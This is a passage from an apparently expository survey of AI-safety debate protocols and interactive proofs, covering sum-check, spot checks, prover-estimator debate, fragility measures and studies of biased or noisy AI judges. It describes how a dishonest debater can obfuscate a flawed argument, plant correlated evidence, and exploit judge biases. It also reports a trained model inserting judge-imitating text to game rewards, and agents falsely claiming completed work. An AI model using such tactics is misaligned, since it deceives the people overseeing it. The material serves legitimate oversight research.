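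Calling a person a black box is rather pessimistic, because people give reasons, they tend to judge similar cases alike, and a language model can often predict their answers. But sum-check needs a formula that the verifier can evaluate at values other than 0 and 1, such as 7, and a person's reasons are not such a formula. A neural network trained to imitate the person could be one in principle, since its calculation is known in full. Sum-check could then prove what the network would say about a billion contracts. The proof would not show where the network and the person disagree, and a prover who benefits from those disagreements would look for them.

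A random oracle is a much worse model of a person. Its verdicts on two contracts that differ only in the position of a comma are unrelated, and knowing whether the number of fair contracts is odd has no practical use. Fortnow advises against drawing conclusions from random oracles, because they contain an enormous amount of information that theorists can design a problem to exploit. The theorem of Chang and colleagues supports this advice, since interactive proofs are a counterexample to Bennett and Gill's 1981 conjecture that whatever is true with almost every oracle is also true without one.

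Learning that a theorem relativises is more informative than learning that it doesn't. A theorem that relativises holds with every oracle, so it holds for human judgement, whatever human judgement is like. A theorem that fails with some oracles may still hold for human judgement, but someone has to say which property of people, or of the task, makes it hold.

### Conclusions that depend on every answer

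Chen and colleagues look for such properties because they want to do without the second debater. Debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally capable and that one is truthful, and Chen and colleagues doubt that either assumption is realistic.

Some restriction is unavoidable. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies a verifier that could do the whole computation itself but uses a proof to save time. (In the random oracle model, or ROM, everyone can consult the same random function.) For an ordinary computation of t steps, cryptographers have proofs that a verifier can check in time that grows only like a power of log t. Barbara and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general if the computation consults a random oracle. For some computations of t steps, the verifier must itself query the oracle on the order of t times,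 so the proof saves no significant time.

Their proof again changes a single answer. If the conclusion depends on 1,000 answers and the verifier checks 100 of them, it will miss a change to a randomly chosen answer 90% of the time. The lying prover doesn't need unlimited computing power, because it just runs the honest prover's program with one of the oracle's answers reversed. The result therefore still holds if the verifier only has to resist provers with limited computing power, and if the prover and verifier exchange many messages.

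The argument works only if one of the oracle's answers can change while all the others stay the same, and if that one change reverses the conclusion. Chen and colleagues have one protocol for oracles in which no answer can change alone, and others for computations whose conclusion doesn't reverse when a single answer changes.

An oracle lacks the first property if it is a low-degree polynomial, since two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. In the protocol for such oracles, the prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding the questions put to the oracle during the computation and the other encoding the answers. The prover shows that the computation reaches the claimed result with these answers. However long the computation was, the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question. It picks a random number u, evaluates both polynomials at u with the prover's help,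 and asks the oracle whether the second value is the right answer to the first.

But the question is almost never about a real case. Chen and colleagues state as a convention that the oracle also answers questions at points that match no real case. Fortnow had already shown that an oracle with this ability lets single-prover proofs reach PSPACE again. The assumption could be reasonable for a database, because someone who holds all the entries can calculate the polynomial's value anywhere. A human judge, however, would again be asked about the contract with x₁ = 7.

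### Spot checks on robust computations

The other approach places no condition on the oracle, so it satisfies Irving's rule, but it works only for some computations. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its conclusion stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are falsified, no matter which ones or how. The definition allows for a false answer to change the questions that follow. The oracle's answers to those questions are true unless they are falsified too, in which case they also count towards ε.

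The simplest protocol works like this:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. The prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, called a hash tree. After that it can reveal any single entry and show that the entry was on the list, but it cannot change the list.
3. The prover shows, with a cryptographic method that Kilian published in 1992, that the computation really asks the listed questions and reaches the claimed conclusion if it receives the listed answers. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so the usual methods work.
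4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
5. The verifier puts these questions to the oracle and accepts if all the answers match.

If at most a fraction ε of the listed answers are false, the conclusion is still correct, because the computation is robust. If more are false, the verifier will probably find one. For ε = 5%, the protocol makes 40 checks, which have about a 13% chance of missing every false answer. That chance falls to about 4.6% with 60 checks and about 1% with 90. These probabilities don't depend on the length of the list.

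A robust computation doesn't need polynomials to spread a lie across many answers, because a prover who wants to change the conclusion must already falsify more than a fraction ε of them. The verifier's checks must still be unpredictable, because a prover who knew which 60 answers would be checked could give those truthfully and falsify all the others.

The hash tree protects the verifier only if the prover's computing power is limited, since a prover with unlimited power could find two lists with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is safe against such a prover. It uses proofs of proximity, in which a verifier looks at a few places in a long text and rejects if the text is far from every acceptable one. Here the text is the list of questions and answers, and the verifier must get the entries it checks from the prover.

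This creates a difficulty if the questions come in levels, each depending on the answers to the ones before. A lying prover could keep several slightly false versions of the early answers and choose among them once it knows what the verifier wants to see. To prevent this, the prover has to send a checksum of the answers at every level before the checking begins. The checksums are long enough that no two versions close to the true list have the same one. With d levels, the verifier needs to ask the oracle roughly d/ε questions instead of 1/ε.

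### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistaken answers can overturn would not mean much.

But their own contract example doesn't fit the assumption. They want every passage to be correct, so one bad passage in 1,000 makes the whole draft bad. Sixty random checks would miss that passage 94% of the time, while a competent opponent would point to it at once. The same is true of a computer program with one hidden security flaw, or any other task where a single exception matters.

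Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against honest mistakes, which are usually scattered, but much less against a prover who chooses where to lie. Suppose 101 people judge each of the 1,000 passages. The prover can hide one bad passage by falsifying 51 of the 101,000 answers, or about 0.05%. The protocol then needs about 4,000 checks, while the verifier could ask one person about every passage with only 1,000 questions. Asking more people about each passage doesn't change this, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number the prover has to falsify. Chen and colleagues list turning the idea of redundancy into a theoretical model as an open problem.

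Questions about averages are more promising. Suppose a draft counts as readable if most of its 1,000 passages are clear. If 700 are clear, a prover who falsifies 5% of the answers can lower the count only to 650, which is still a majority. But this task is still not robust under the strict definition, which has to hold for every possible draft. If only 520 passages are clear, 50 false answers would reverse the conclusion. One would have to exclude such close cases or let the verifier leave them undecided.

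An honest prover also has to know how the person would answer every question on the list. In the model, it can consult the oracle as often as it needs. A real AI system would have to predict most of the answers, since the point of the protocol is to spare people the work. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, it passes 60 checks only 55% of the time, because the verifier rejects after one mismatch. A more lenient verifier could make 300 checks and accept up to eight mismatches. The system with 99% accuracy would then fail less than 1% of the time, and a prover with more than 5% false answers would pass less than 4% of the time.

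## Debaters with limited computing power

A competent opponent is more effective than a spot check because it can point directly to the flaw. In the theorems, Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can always do this. A real AI system might detect that an argument is wrong but be unable to identify which step to dispute.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two random 300-digit primes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses this kind of number to show what can go wrong. Both debaters can quickly find out that Alice's claim is false by using the Miller–Rabin test. But the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The security of RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding such factors.

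Alice argues that the number has no factor in the lower half of the candidate range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false. When Bob disputes one, she splits that half again, and so on until a single candidate is left, which the judge can test by division. To expose the false claim, Bob would have to dispute the part containing the smaller factor every time, but he doesn't know that factor and has to guess. Alice therefore almost certainly ends up truthfully claiming that the last candidate is not a factor.

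Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. A judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, so this particular trick is harmless, but most questions have no such test. There is also a general recipe. To defend a claim C, Alice picks a statement B whose truth neither debater knows, and puts forward two statements:

1. If B is true, then C is true.
2. If statement 1 is true, then C is true.

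In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if C is true, both statements are true. If C is false, exactly one of them is false, the first when B is true and the second when B is false. Alice can support each statement with two more in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements. If C is false, exactly one of these is false, and Bob can't tell which.

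Statements of this form would not fool anyone. But in their debates about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could get the same effect with steps that looked like ordinary physics.

The judge cannot reject every long argument that Bob doubts, because honest arguments can be just as long and a dishonest Bob can also claim that there must be a flaw somewhere. An opponent's only advantage over a random check is knowing where the flaw is. If one step in N is false and nobody knows which, Bob loses that advantage and, like a random check, finds the false step with probability at most 1/N. To find the one false statement among 1,024 with 95% probability, the judge would have to check 973 of them.

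One can then trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to check completely or that stay correct unless many steps are false.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) restricts debate to arguments that the debaters can write out in full. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater must work efficiently, though the dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

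If a computation takes T steps, Alice writes out all of them. Whenever the computation calls for a human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. Bob repeats the computation and names a step that Alice got wrong. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one question to a person, however large T is. Each debater needs about T log T steps, somewhat more than the computation itself.

This format again relies on pointing, and nobody tosses a coin. Obfuscation fails because Bob can redo every step that Alice could write down. To defend her claim about the 600-digit number, she would have to write out about 10³⁰⁰ divisions. The same requirement excludes true claims whose full argument is too long to write out, even if both debaters know they are true.

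### Why halving fails when the answers are random

This simple form of doubly-efficient debate assumes that every question to a person has one right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a more realistic model, in which each question goes to a person picked at random. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. People will disagree about some of the studies, so for those one can only say what share of people would call the study flawed, for instance 75%.

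Such answers cause the same problem for the 2018 halving debate as chance events in a simulation do. Suppose a contract passes if at least 90 of 100 randomly chosen people approve of it, and opinion is evenly divided. The chance that it passes is below 1 in 10¹⁶, but Alice still claims that it will probably pass. She gives the halfway state as 45 approvals from the first 50 people. If Bob disputes this half, she says that 23 of the first 25 approved. In the end she has to defend a statement such as "the seventh person approved", and the judge can only confirm that this might well happen.

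Bob cannot compare Alice's halfway state with a true one, because a random process has no true halfway state until somebody runs it. Fixing all the random numbers before the debate solves this for a simulation. If the process relies on people's answers, though, the same fix would mean asking them every question beforehand, which is the work that debate is supposed to save.

### Drawing each answer as it comes up

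Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have the debaters go through the process from beginning to end, and settle each random answer only when they reach it:

1. Alice states the probability that a random person would say yes to the next question, say 75%.
2. A separate copy of Alice and a separate copy of Bob each name a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the copies name 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the result is 0.43.
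3. The answer counts as yes if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. Since 0.43 is less than 0.75, the answer here is yes.
4. Bob may stop the debate at any step if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to a random sample of people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides it.

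The debaters supply the coins here, and both see each result as soon as the copies have answered. The result is fair if at least one copy is honest, as when two debaters toss coins for a judge. The coins are meant to stop Alice from choosing her own path through the process.

They do so only if she states her probability first. If she knew the result would be 0.745, she could say 74% instead of 75% and turn a yes into a no, and Bob would have trouble proving such a small error. The judge uses randomness only after Bob has stopped the debate, to choose which people to ask.

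Errors too small to prove can still add up over a long process. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising people's answers to a yes-or-no question. If each of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of being reported wrongly, the average hardly changes, but a result that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd will be wrong about 43% of the time. Their theorem therefore requires a bound K on how much such errors can affect the result. If no single probability is off by more than ε, the probability of the final result must be off by at most K times ε.

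Under this condition, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result as reliable as needed. The number of people to ask grows with the square of K but not with the length of the process. Even for K = 1, the judge has to measure a percentage to within a sixth of a percentage point, and the paper's formula gives a sample of about 20 million answers to a single question. That is more than necessary, but an ordinary sample-size calculation still gives several hundred thousand.

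### Asking the opponent for probabilities

For arguments that are too long to write out, the debaters need to examine one branch without ever unfolding the rest. Prover-estimator debate allows this by giving Bob an easier task. He does not have to say which of Alice's statements is false, only how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then has to find a mistake in his figures. A round goes like this:

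1. Bob has stated how likely he thinks Alice's main claim is. Alice says whether this figure is too high, too low or about right, and lists a few subclaims that together settle the main claim.
2. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. A source of randomness that neither debater controls draws one combination according to Bob's figures. This combination makes the main claim either true or false.
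4. The judge compares the outcome with Bob's figure for the main claim. Alice gains points if the outcome differs from the figure in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round. In the last round, a person's answer takes the place of the draw.

Suppose Alice's main claim requires ten subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He can then consistently give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and call the main claim certainly false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim for the next round, but Bob's 90% will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again one level down, he will be off by about one percentage point. Her score is proportional to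 his error, so Bob doesn't need to locate the flaw to keep her gain close to zero.

Bob can't assign doubts carelessly. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent and each as 90% likely, the main claim would be true in 35% of the draws. This would contradict his statement that the main claim is certainly false, and Alice would gain points from the contradiction.

The coin tosses in step 3 avoid the need to work out the exact probability that Bob's figures imply for the main claim. For ten subclaims, that calculation can mean going through 1,024 combinations. Averaged over many draws, Alice's score is the same as if the calculation had been done. Both debaters see the draw, but it has to come after Alice has said whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. Suppose Bob correctly puts a claim at 50%. If Alice could foresee that the draw would make the claim true, she could call his figure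 too low and gain half a point even though it was correct.

### Why some true arguments lose

The method cannot distinguish obfuscated arguments from true ones that are equally delicate. Suppose Alice's main claim rests on 100 subclaims that are all true. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice can gain very little by being honest. If one of the 100 were false and nobody knew which, Bob would say the same thing and be right.

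*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* resolves the ambiguity in favour of safety by having Alice's argument fail in both cases. An honest Alice can count on a good score only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the main claim's probability only a little. The stakes also grow each round, so if Bob keeps his false figures consistent for a while, Alice loses points but wins back more when a person's answer finally exposes him.

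The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in its main theorem. That definition limited how far Bob could shift the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, so he could not cast doubt on many subclaims at once. But a dishonest Bob may well say that if one study is bad, the others from the same laboratory are bad too. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits only how far he can shift each subclaim's overall probability.

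Correlated evidence also threatens a method that the 2025 version proposed for making arguments stable, which was to support each subclaim with many independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority. According to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, Alice can supply evidence that passes every independence check a judge could run but is correlated enough to destroy the majority's margin of safety.

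The protection against a dishonest Alice is also limited. The theorem shows that for every fixed Alice there is a Bob who wins on average, over many questions, without needing much more computing power than she has. But the proof constructs this Bob with a procedure that requires the correct answers, so training would have to find him in some other way. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

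In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first complete test of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used reasoning tasks on long texts, with answers that a program could check. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Letting the opponent toss coins

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol that handles the same stable arguments. Bob gives no probabilities. He only makes sure that Alice's conclusion doesn't hang on too few answers, and then picks a subclaim at random:

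1. Alice splits the main claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Together these must imply the answer she gave for the main claim.
2. Bob works out how fragile the conclusion is. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. It becomes the new main claim.
4. After d levels, a person answers the question that is left. Alice wins if the answer matches hers.

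Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says 66 papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she lied about it is at least 17/66, or about 26%. With more papers and the same claimed two-thirds support, this minimum approaches 1/4.

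If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to create the majority. Bob would find it with probability 1/50 by checking one of those papers at random, and would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the protocol, he only has to show that the conclusion is too fragile, and Alice loses. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because one should distrust an argument that combines many vague human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong.

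### Measuring fragility

The measure of fragility is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Roughly, ρ is the largest number of sensitive blocks that share no answers. In the example with 66 supporting papers, any 17 form a sensitive block, so there are three separate blocks, with 15 papers left over.

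The word "fractional" means that blocks may overlap if they count only in part. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w(B), and ρ is the solution of a linear programme:

- Make the sum of all the weights w(B) as large as possible.
- No weight may be negative.
- For each answer i, the weights of the blocks that contain i may add up to at most 1.

Spreading the weight evenly over all blocks of 17 papers gives a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. For a large number of papers with two-thirds support, ρ is 4.

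Bob gets his probabilities from the dual of this programme, which has the same optimal value. The dual gives each answer i a nonnegative weight t(i) and makes the total weight as small as possible, while keeping the sum of the weights in every sensitive block at 1 or more. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other papers get 0. Bob then picks answer i with probability t(i)/ρ.

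If the main claim is false, this gives him a chance of at least 1/ρ of picking one of Alice's false answers. Correcting all of them would reverse her conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ.

| Alice's answers about 99 papers | What the main claim requires | Lies needed if it is false | ρ | Chance of hitting a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
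| All 99 support it | A majority | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 support it | A majority | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 support it | A majority | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 support it | All of them | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The weights can differ. Suppose the claim requires a majority of the papers and also a statistician's approval. The approval is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets weight 1, which raises ρ from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob then checks the approval about 20% of the time, whereas he would check it 1% of the time if he chose uniformly among all 100 answers. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition behind Chen and colleagues' single-prover spot checks corresponds to the special case of equal weights.

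The same ρ measures stability in prover-estimator debate. If Bob may misstate the probability of each subclaim by one percentage point, he can shift the probability of the main claim by up to ρ points. The maximum shift is 3.9 points in the example with 66 supporting papers and 99 points in the last row of the table.

### How many runs it takes

If Alice lies about the main claim, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so after d levels the debate ends at a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a limit of ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1/64, and 191 runs catch a lying Alice with at least 95% probability. A person answers one question per run. If each claim has 99 subclaims, a full search would require 99³, or 970,299, questions.

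The saving is large, but the number of runs quadruples with every level. At ten levels, 95% certainty takes about 3.1 million runs.

Bob tosses the coins in this protocol, and Alice sees the result because she has to defend the subclaim he picks. She must not be able to predict the result, or she would answer that subclaim truthfully and lie about the others. In the halving debate, Bob's choices could be entirely predictable because he reacted to the lie itself. Here he doesn't know where the lie is, so he relies on Alice not knowing which subclaim he will pick. A verifier facing a single prover relies on the same unpredictability.

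Bob's coins need to be fair only when he is the honest debater. If Alice has told the truth throughout, every subclaim he could pick is true, so she always wins. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does and whatever the question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees less, because Bob in that protocol has to be adapted to a particular Alice and wins only on average.

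### Could a cleverer protocol do better?

Li and colleagues prove that if human judgement is a black box, no protocol can use far fewer questions than this one. Suppose an argument has d levels, the fragility is at least ρ at every step, and all the questions at the bottom are different. To reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, the checking side must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. With three levels, ρ = 4 and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 questions, and the protocol uses 191.

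The example with 66 supporting papers shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the papers support the claim and the checker asks about m of them. Among the sets of 17 supporting papers, at least one receives no more than the average share of the questions, 17m/66. If the facts change so that these 17 papers no longer support the claim, and Alice argues exactly as before, the checker notices only if it asks about one of the 17. This happens with probability at most 17m/66, or m/ρ. With several levels, one can choose such a set at each level, and the shares multiply.

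The bound rests on some assumptions that favour Bob, namely that he is honest, sees the whole argument and works with the judge as a single checker. But it counts every question that he or the judge puts to human judgement, so it does not apply to an opponent who can tell which subclaim is false without asking, like the ideal Bob of the halving debate.

Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols must drop the black-box assumption. They find it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement the way the sum-check protocol uses the structure of a formula. A weaker assumption might be enough, or Bob might be able to exploit the fact that Alice's computing power is also limited.

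### Could the judge do the sampling?

The argument for the 1/ρ chance still holds if someone other than Alice's opponent picks the subclaim. Bob picks it using only fair coins, Alice's stated answers and the rule that connects the subclaims to the main claim, and the judge has access to all three. For a majority vote, computing the weights takes one division. A computer working for the judge could therefore pick the subclaims instead of Bob, which would turn the debate into a proof with one prover and visible coins.

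Bob would still be useful when the rule is complicated. With 99 subclaims there can be up to 2⁹⁹ sensitive blocks, and the judge may be unable to find good weights. Alice could then propose the weights, and Bob could object by naming a sensitive block whose weights add up to less than 1. The judge could check this objection with a short sum.

Bob may also choose better than a coin if he has a hunch about where Alice lied. He may be unable to prove which of the 66 papers she has misreported, but if he suspects five and is usually right, he will catch her much more often than 26% of the time. But a trained Bob may develop preferences that Alice learns to predict, and she can then put her lies where he seldom looks. The judge could guard against this by letting Bob choose in half of the runs and tossing coins in the other half. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 382 runs would then catch a lying Alice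 with 95% probability even if Bob's own choices never caught her.

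## Random and unpredictable judging in natural-language debates

Random checks catch a lie only if the judge recognises it on sight. In a natural-language debate, the judge is a person or a language model with habits, such as favouring long answers, and a debater can win by exploiting a habit instead of hiding a false step. Random choices can help such a judge by making a bias favour each side equally often, so that it cancels out, or by averaging out the noise in a judge who might decide differently on another run. They can also keep the debaters from knowing something they would exploit, and only this use resembles what coins do in an interactive proof.

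### Shuffling the order of the speeches

Many judges favour the text they read first, or the one they read last. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three language models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to pick the same answer both times for 25% of the pairs, a small Qwen model for 44%, and Llama 3 8B for 76%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight models compared chatbot replies containing advertisements, the average failure rate was 31% and the lowest was 24%.

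These rates combine position bias with random noise, because a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run will also contradict itself when the order changes. Noise should favour both positions about equally, so the direction of the contradictions distinguishes the two. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted how often models comparing summaries favoured each position. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order, choosing the second text both times in 794 cases and the first both times in just one. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave only 142 such verdicts, favouring the second position in 68 and the first in 38.

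The direction of a judge's position bias can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the second text in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Anyone using a fixed handicap, like the extra points the second player gets in Go, would therefore have to measure it separately for each judge and each kind of debate.

Shuffling the order of the speeches removes the average advantage of position, even if nobody has measured the judge's bias. Suppose a judge finds the truth 90% of the time when the honest speech comes second and 50% of the time when it comes first. With a random order, the honest side wins 70% of the time, and neither debater is favored on average by its position. Each single verdict is still as biased as before, but the bias becomes noise that evens out over many debates.

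Judging every debate in both orders needs no coin and achieves more than picking the order at random, though it takes twice as many verdicts. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge in this example is right both times in 45% of debates and wrong both times in 5%, so verdicts that agree are right nine times out of ten. In the other half of debates the verdicts conflict, and the organisers can call a tie or bring in another judge. Random order makes more sense when the bias is small or there are too many texts to try every order. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used model judges that ranked five responses at a time, and drew a new order for every call. A response's chance of being ranked first varied only between 18% and 22% with its position.

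The order in which the debaters speak is harder to neutralise than the order in which the judge reads their speeches, because whoever speaks second can answer what the first has said. In the handwritten-digit experiment, for example, moving second helped the honest player. Swapping the speeches afterwards would put replies before the statements they reply to. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having both debaters write each round at the same time, then showing every debate in both orders. When simultaneous speeches are shuffled, neither debater knows while writing whether the judge will read its speech last, whereas debaters who take turns can see the order.

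### Asking the same judge again

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely word, but its verdicts can still vary. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 difficult chatbot prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 of the prompts. On the other 10 prompts, two runs disagreed about a third of the time, roughly as often as they would if the judge gave one verdict in 80% of runs and another in 20%.

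*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a much higher rate. When the researchers repeated the evaluation unchanged, 21.2% of the outcomes on single prompts changed. They had chosen two almost equally good models, so close calls were common. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points between repetitions, but by up to four points when they replaced the judge.

Judges are more consistent when the question is clearer. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read reports by AI agents that had left work unfinished, and decided whether each report admitted this, omitted it or falsely claimed completion. It judged 774 cases eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of them. Debates between two strong systems are probably more like the close comparisons than these clear-cut cases, since each side tries to make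 its case look good.

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict strengthens whichever tendency the judge already has. If the judge favours the truth in 70% of runs on a debate, a majority of nine runs favours it 90% of the time. If the judge favours the truth in only 30% of runs, the majority is right only 10% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar effect in essay marking, where "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Much of the variation between repeated marks came from the temperature setting, but each judge's severity hardly depended on it. Between temperature 0 and 0.7, none of the eleven judges' average marks shifted by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

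The training experiments of Kenton and colleagues give little support to the idea that a judge is harder to exploit when noise makes its individual verdicts unpredictable. Their judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes, for example 0.75 for six out of eight. When the model was trained without an opponent, it learned to insert text that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The inserted text made each of the eight votes more likely to be favourable, so it worked even though no single vote could be predicted.

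### Three judges with three weaknesses

Noise within one judge doesn't remove that judge's weaknesses, but different judges may have different weaknesses. Suppose that long speeches fool the first of three judges, invented quotations fool the second, and text that imitates a verdict fools the third, but they all decide correctly otherwise. Alice defends a false claim and has room for only one of these tricks.

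Suppose each of three judges falls for a different trick, and a debater can use only one trick per debate. If she knows who will judge, she uses that judge's trick and always wins. If the organisers pick a judge at random after the debate, she wins a third of the time, whichever trick she uses. If all three judges vote, she always loses, because her trick fools only one of them.

The comparison changes when she has room for two tricks, or finds one that fools everybody.

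| Who decides | Alice uses one trick | Alice uses two tricks | Alice has a trick that fools all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge Alice knows in advance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One judge drawn after the debate | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| A majority of all three | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The entries are Alice's chances of winning. Voting beats drawing when she can fool only a minority of the judges, and does worse when she can fool a majority. With one trick, Alice loses the vote even if she knows all three judges and their weaknesses, so the vote doesn't need to be unpredictable. The draw helps only because she has to choose her trick before she knows the result.

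Each judge must also be equally likely to be drawn. If the first judge decided half of all debates, Alice would write long speeches and win half the time. Neither arrangement helps when all the judges share a weakness.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at AISI, applies this reasoning to people. Debaters can steer the argument towards the jurors' blind spots, and if the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse. If 60% of a large population falls for a trick, a randomly chosen juror is fooled 60% of the time, most of a three-person jury 65% of the time, and most of a nine-person jury 73% of the time.

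### How different real judges are

The value of a panel therefore depends on how often judges make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and the nine judges were worth 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. That is 4.8 for the first group and 2.6 for the second, however many judges sit on the panel.

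In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. On these items, the verdict is wrong whether one judge decides, all nine vote, or the organisers pick a judge at random.

A jury of several models can be barely more accurate than a single good judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries judged answers correctly 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. The leading models shared most of their mistakes. However, these tests used ordinary material, and nobody was searching for weaknesses the judges shared, as a trained debater would.

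Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test of judging panels in debates. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experimental conditions and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% for single judges who read a debate, from 43.1% to 62.5% for majority votes, and from 45.8% to 65.3% for votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence.

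Most of this improvement seems to come from the debate rather than the vote. Carro and colleagues recombined the answers of people from two of the conditions instead of recruiting separate voters. In that combined group, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting appears to have added about one percentage point and weighting by confidence about four. Letting people discuss the debate with one another before their final answer did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

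Carro and colleagues came close to building the three-judge game with language models as judges. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the subject. After reading the debate, copies with the true belief answered correctly 93% of the time and copies with the false belief 8% of the time, so picking a copy at random gives about 51%. Panels of three, half of which had a majority with the false belief, reached 53.8% by voting, and panels of seven reached 56.3%. Neither was a statistically significant improvement on the panels' accuracy before the debate. The vote mostly reflected what the majority already believed. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may only have been following the instruction to hold a belief.

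When seven judges of the same model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, but when the seven judges had a mix of models and personas, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment doesn't show whether the models or the personas made the difference, and it didn't test mixed panels that voted without discussion.

Judges from different backgrounds may also vary less than one would wish, because they would still share the weaknesses that most people have. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which tests whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one debater an edge, cites evidence that even trained judges are prone to anchoring (relying too much on the first figure they hear), hindsight bias and errors with statistics.

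### Drawing one judge from a pool

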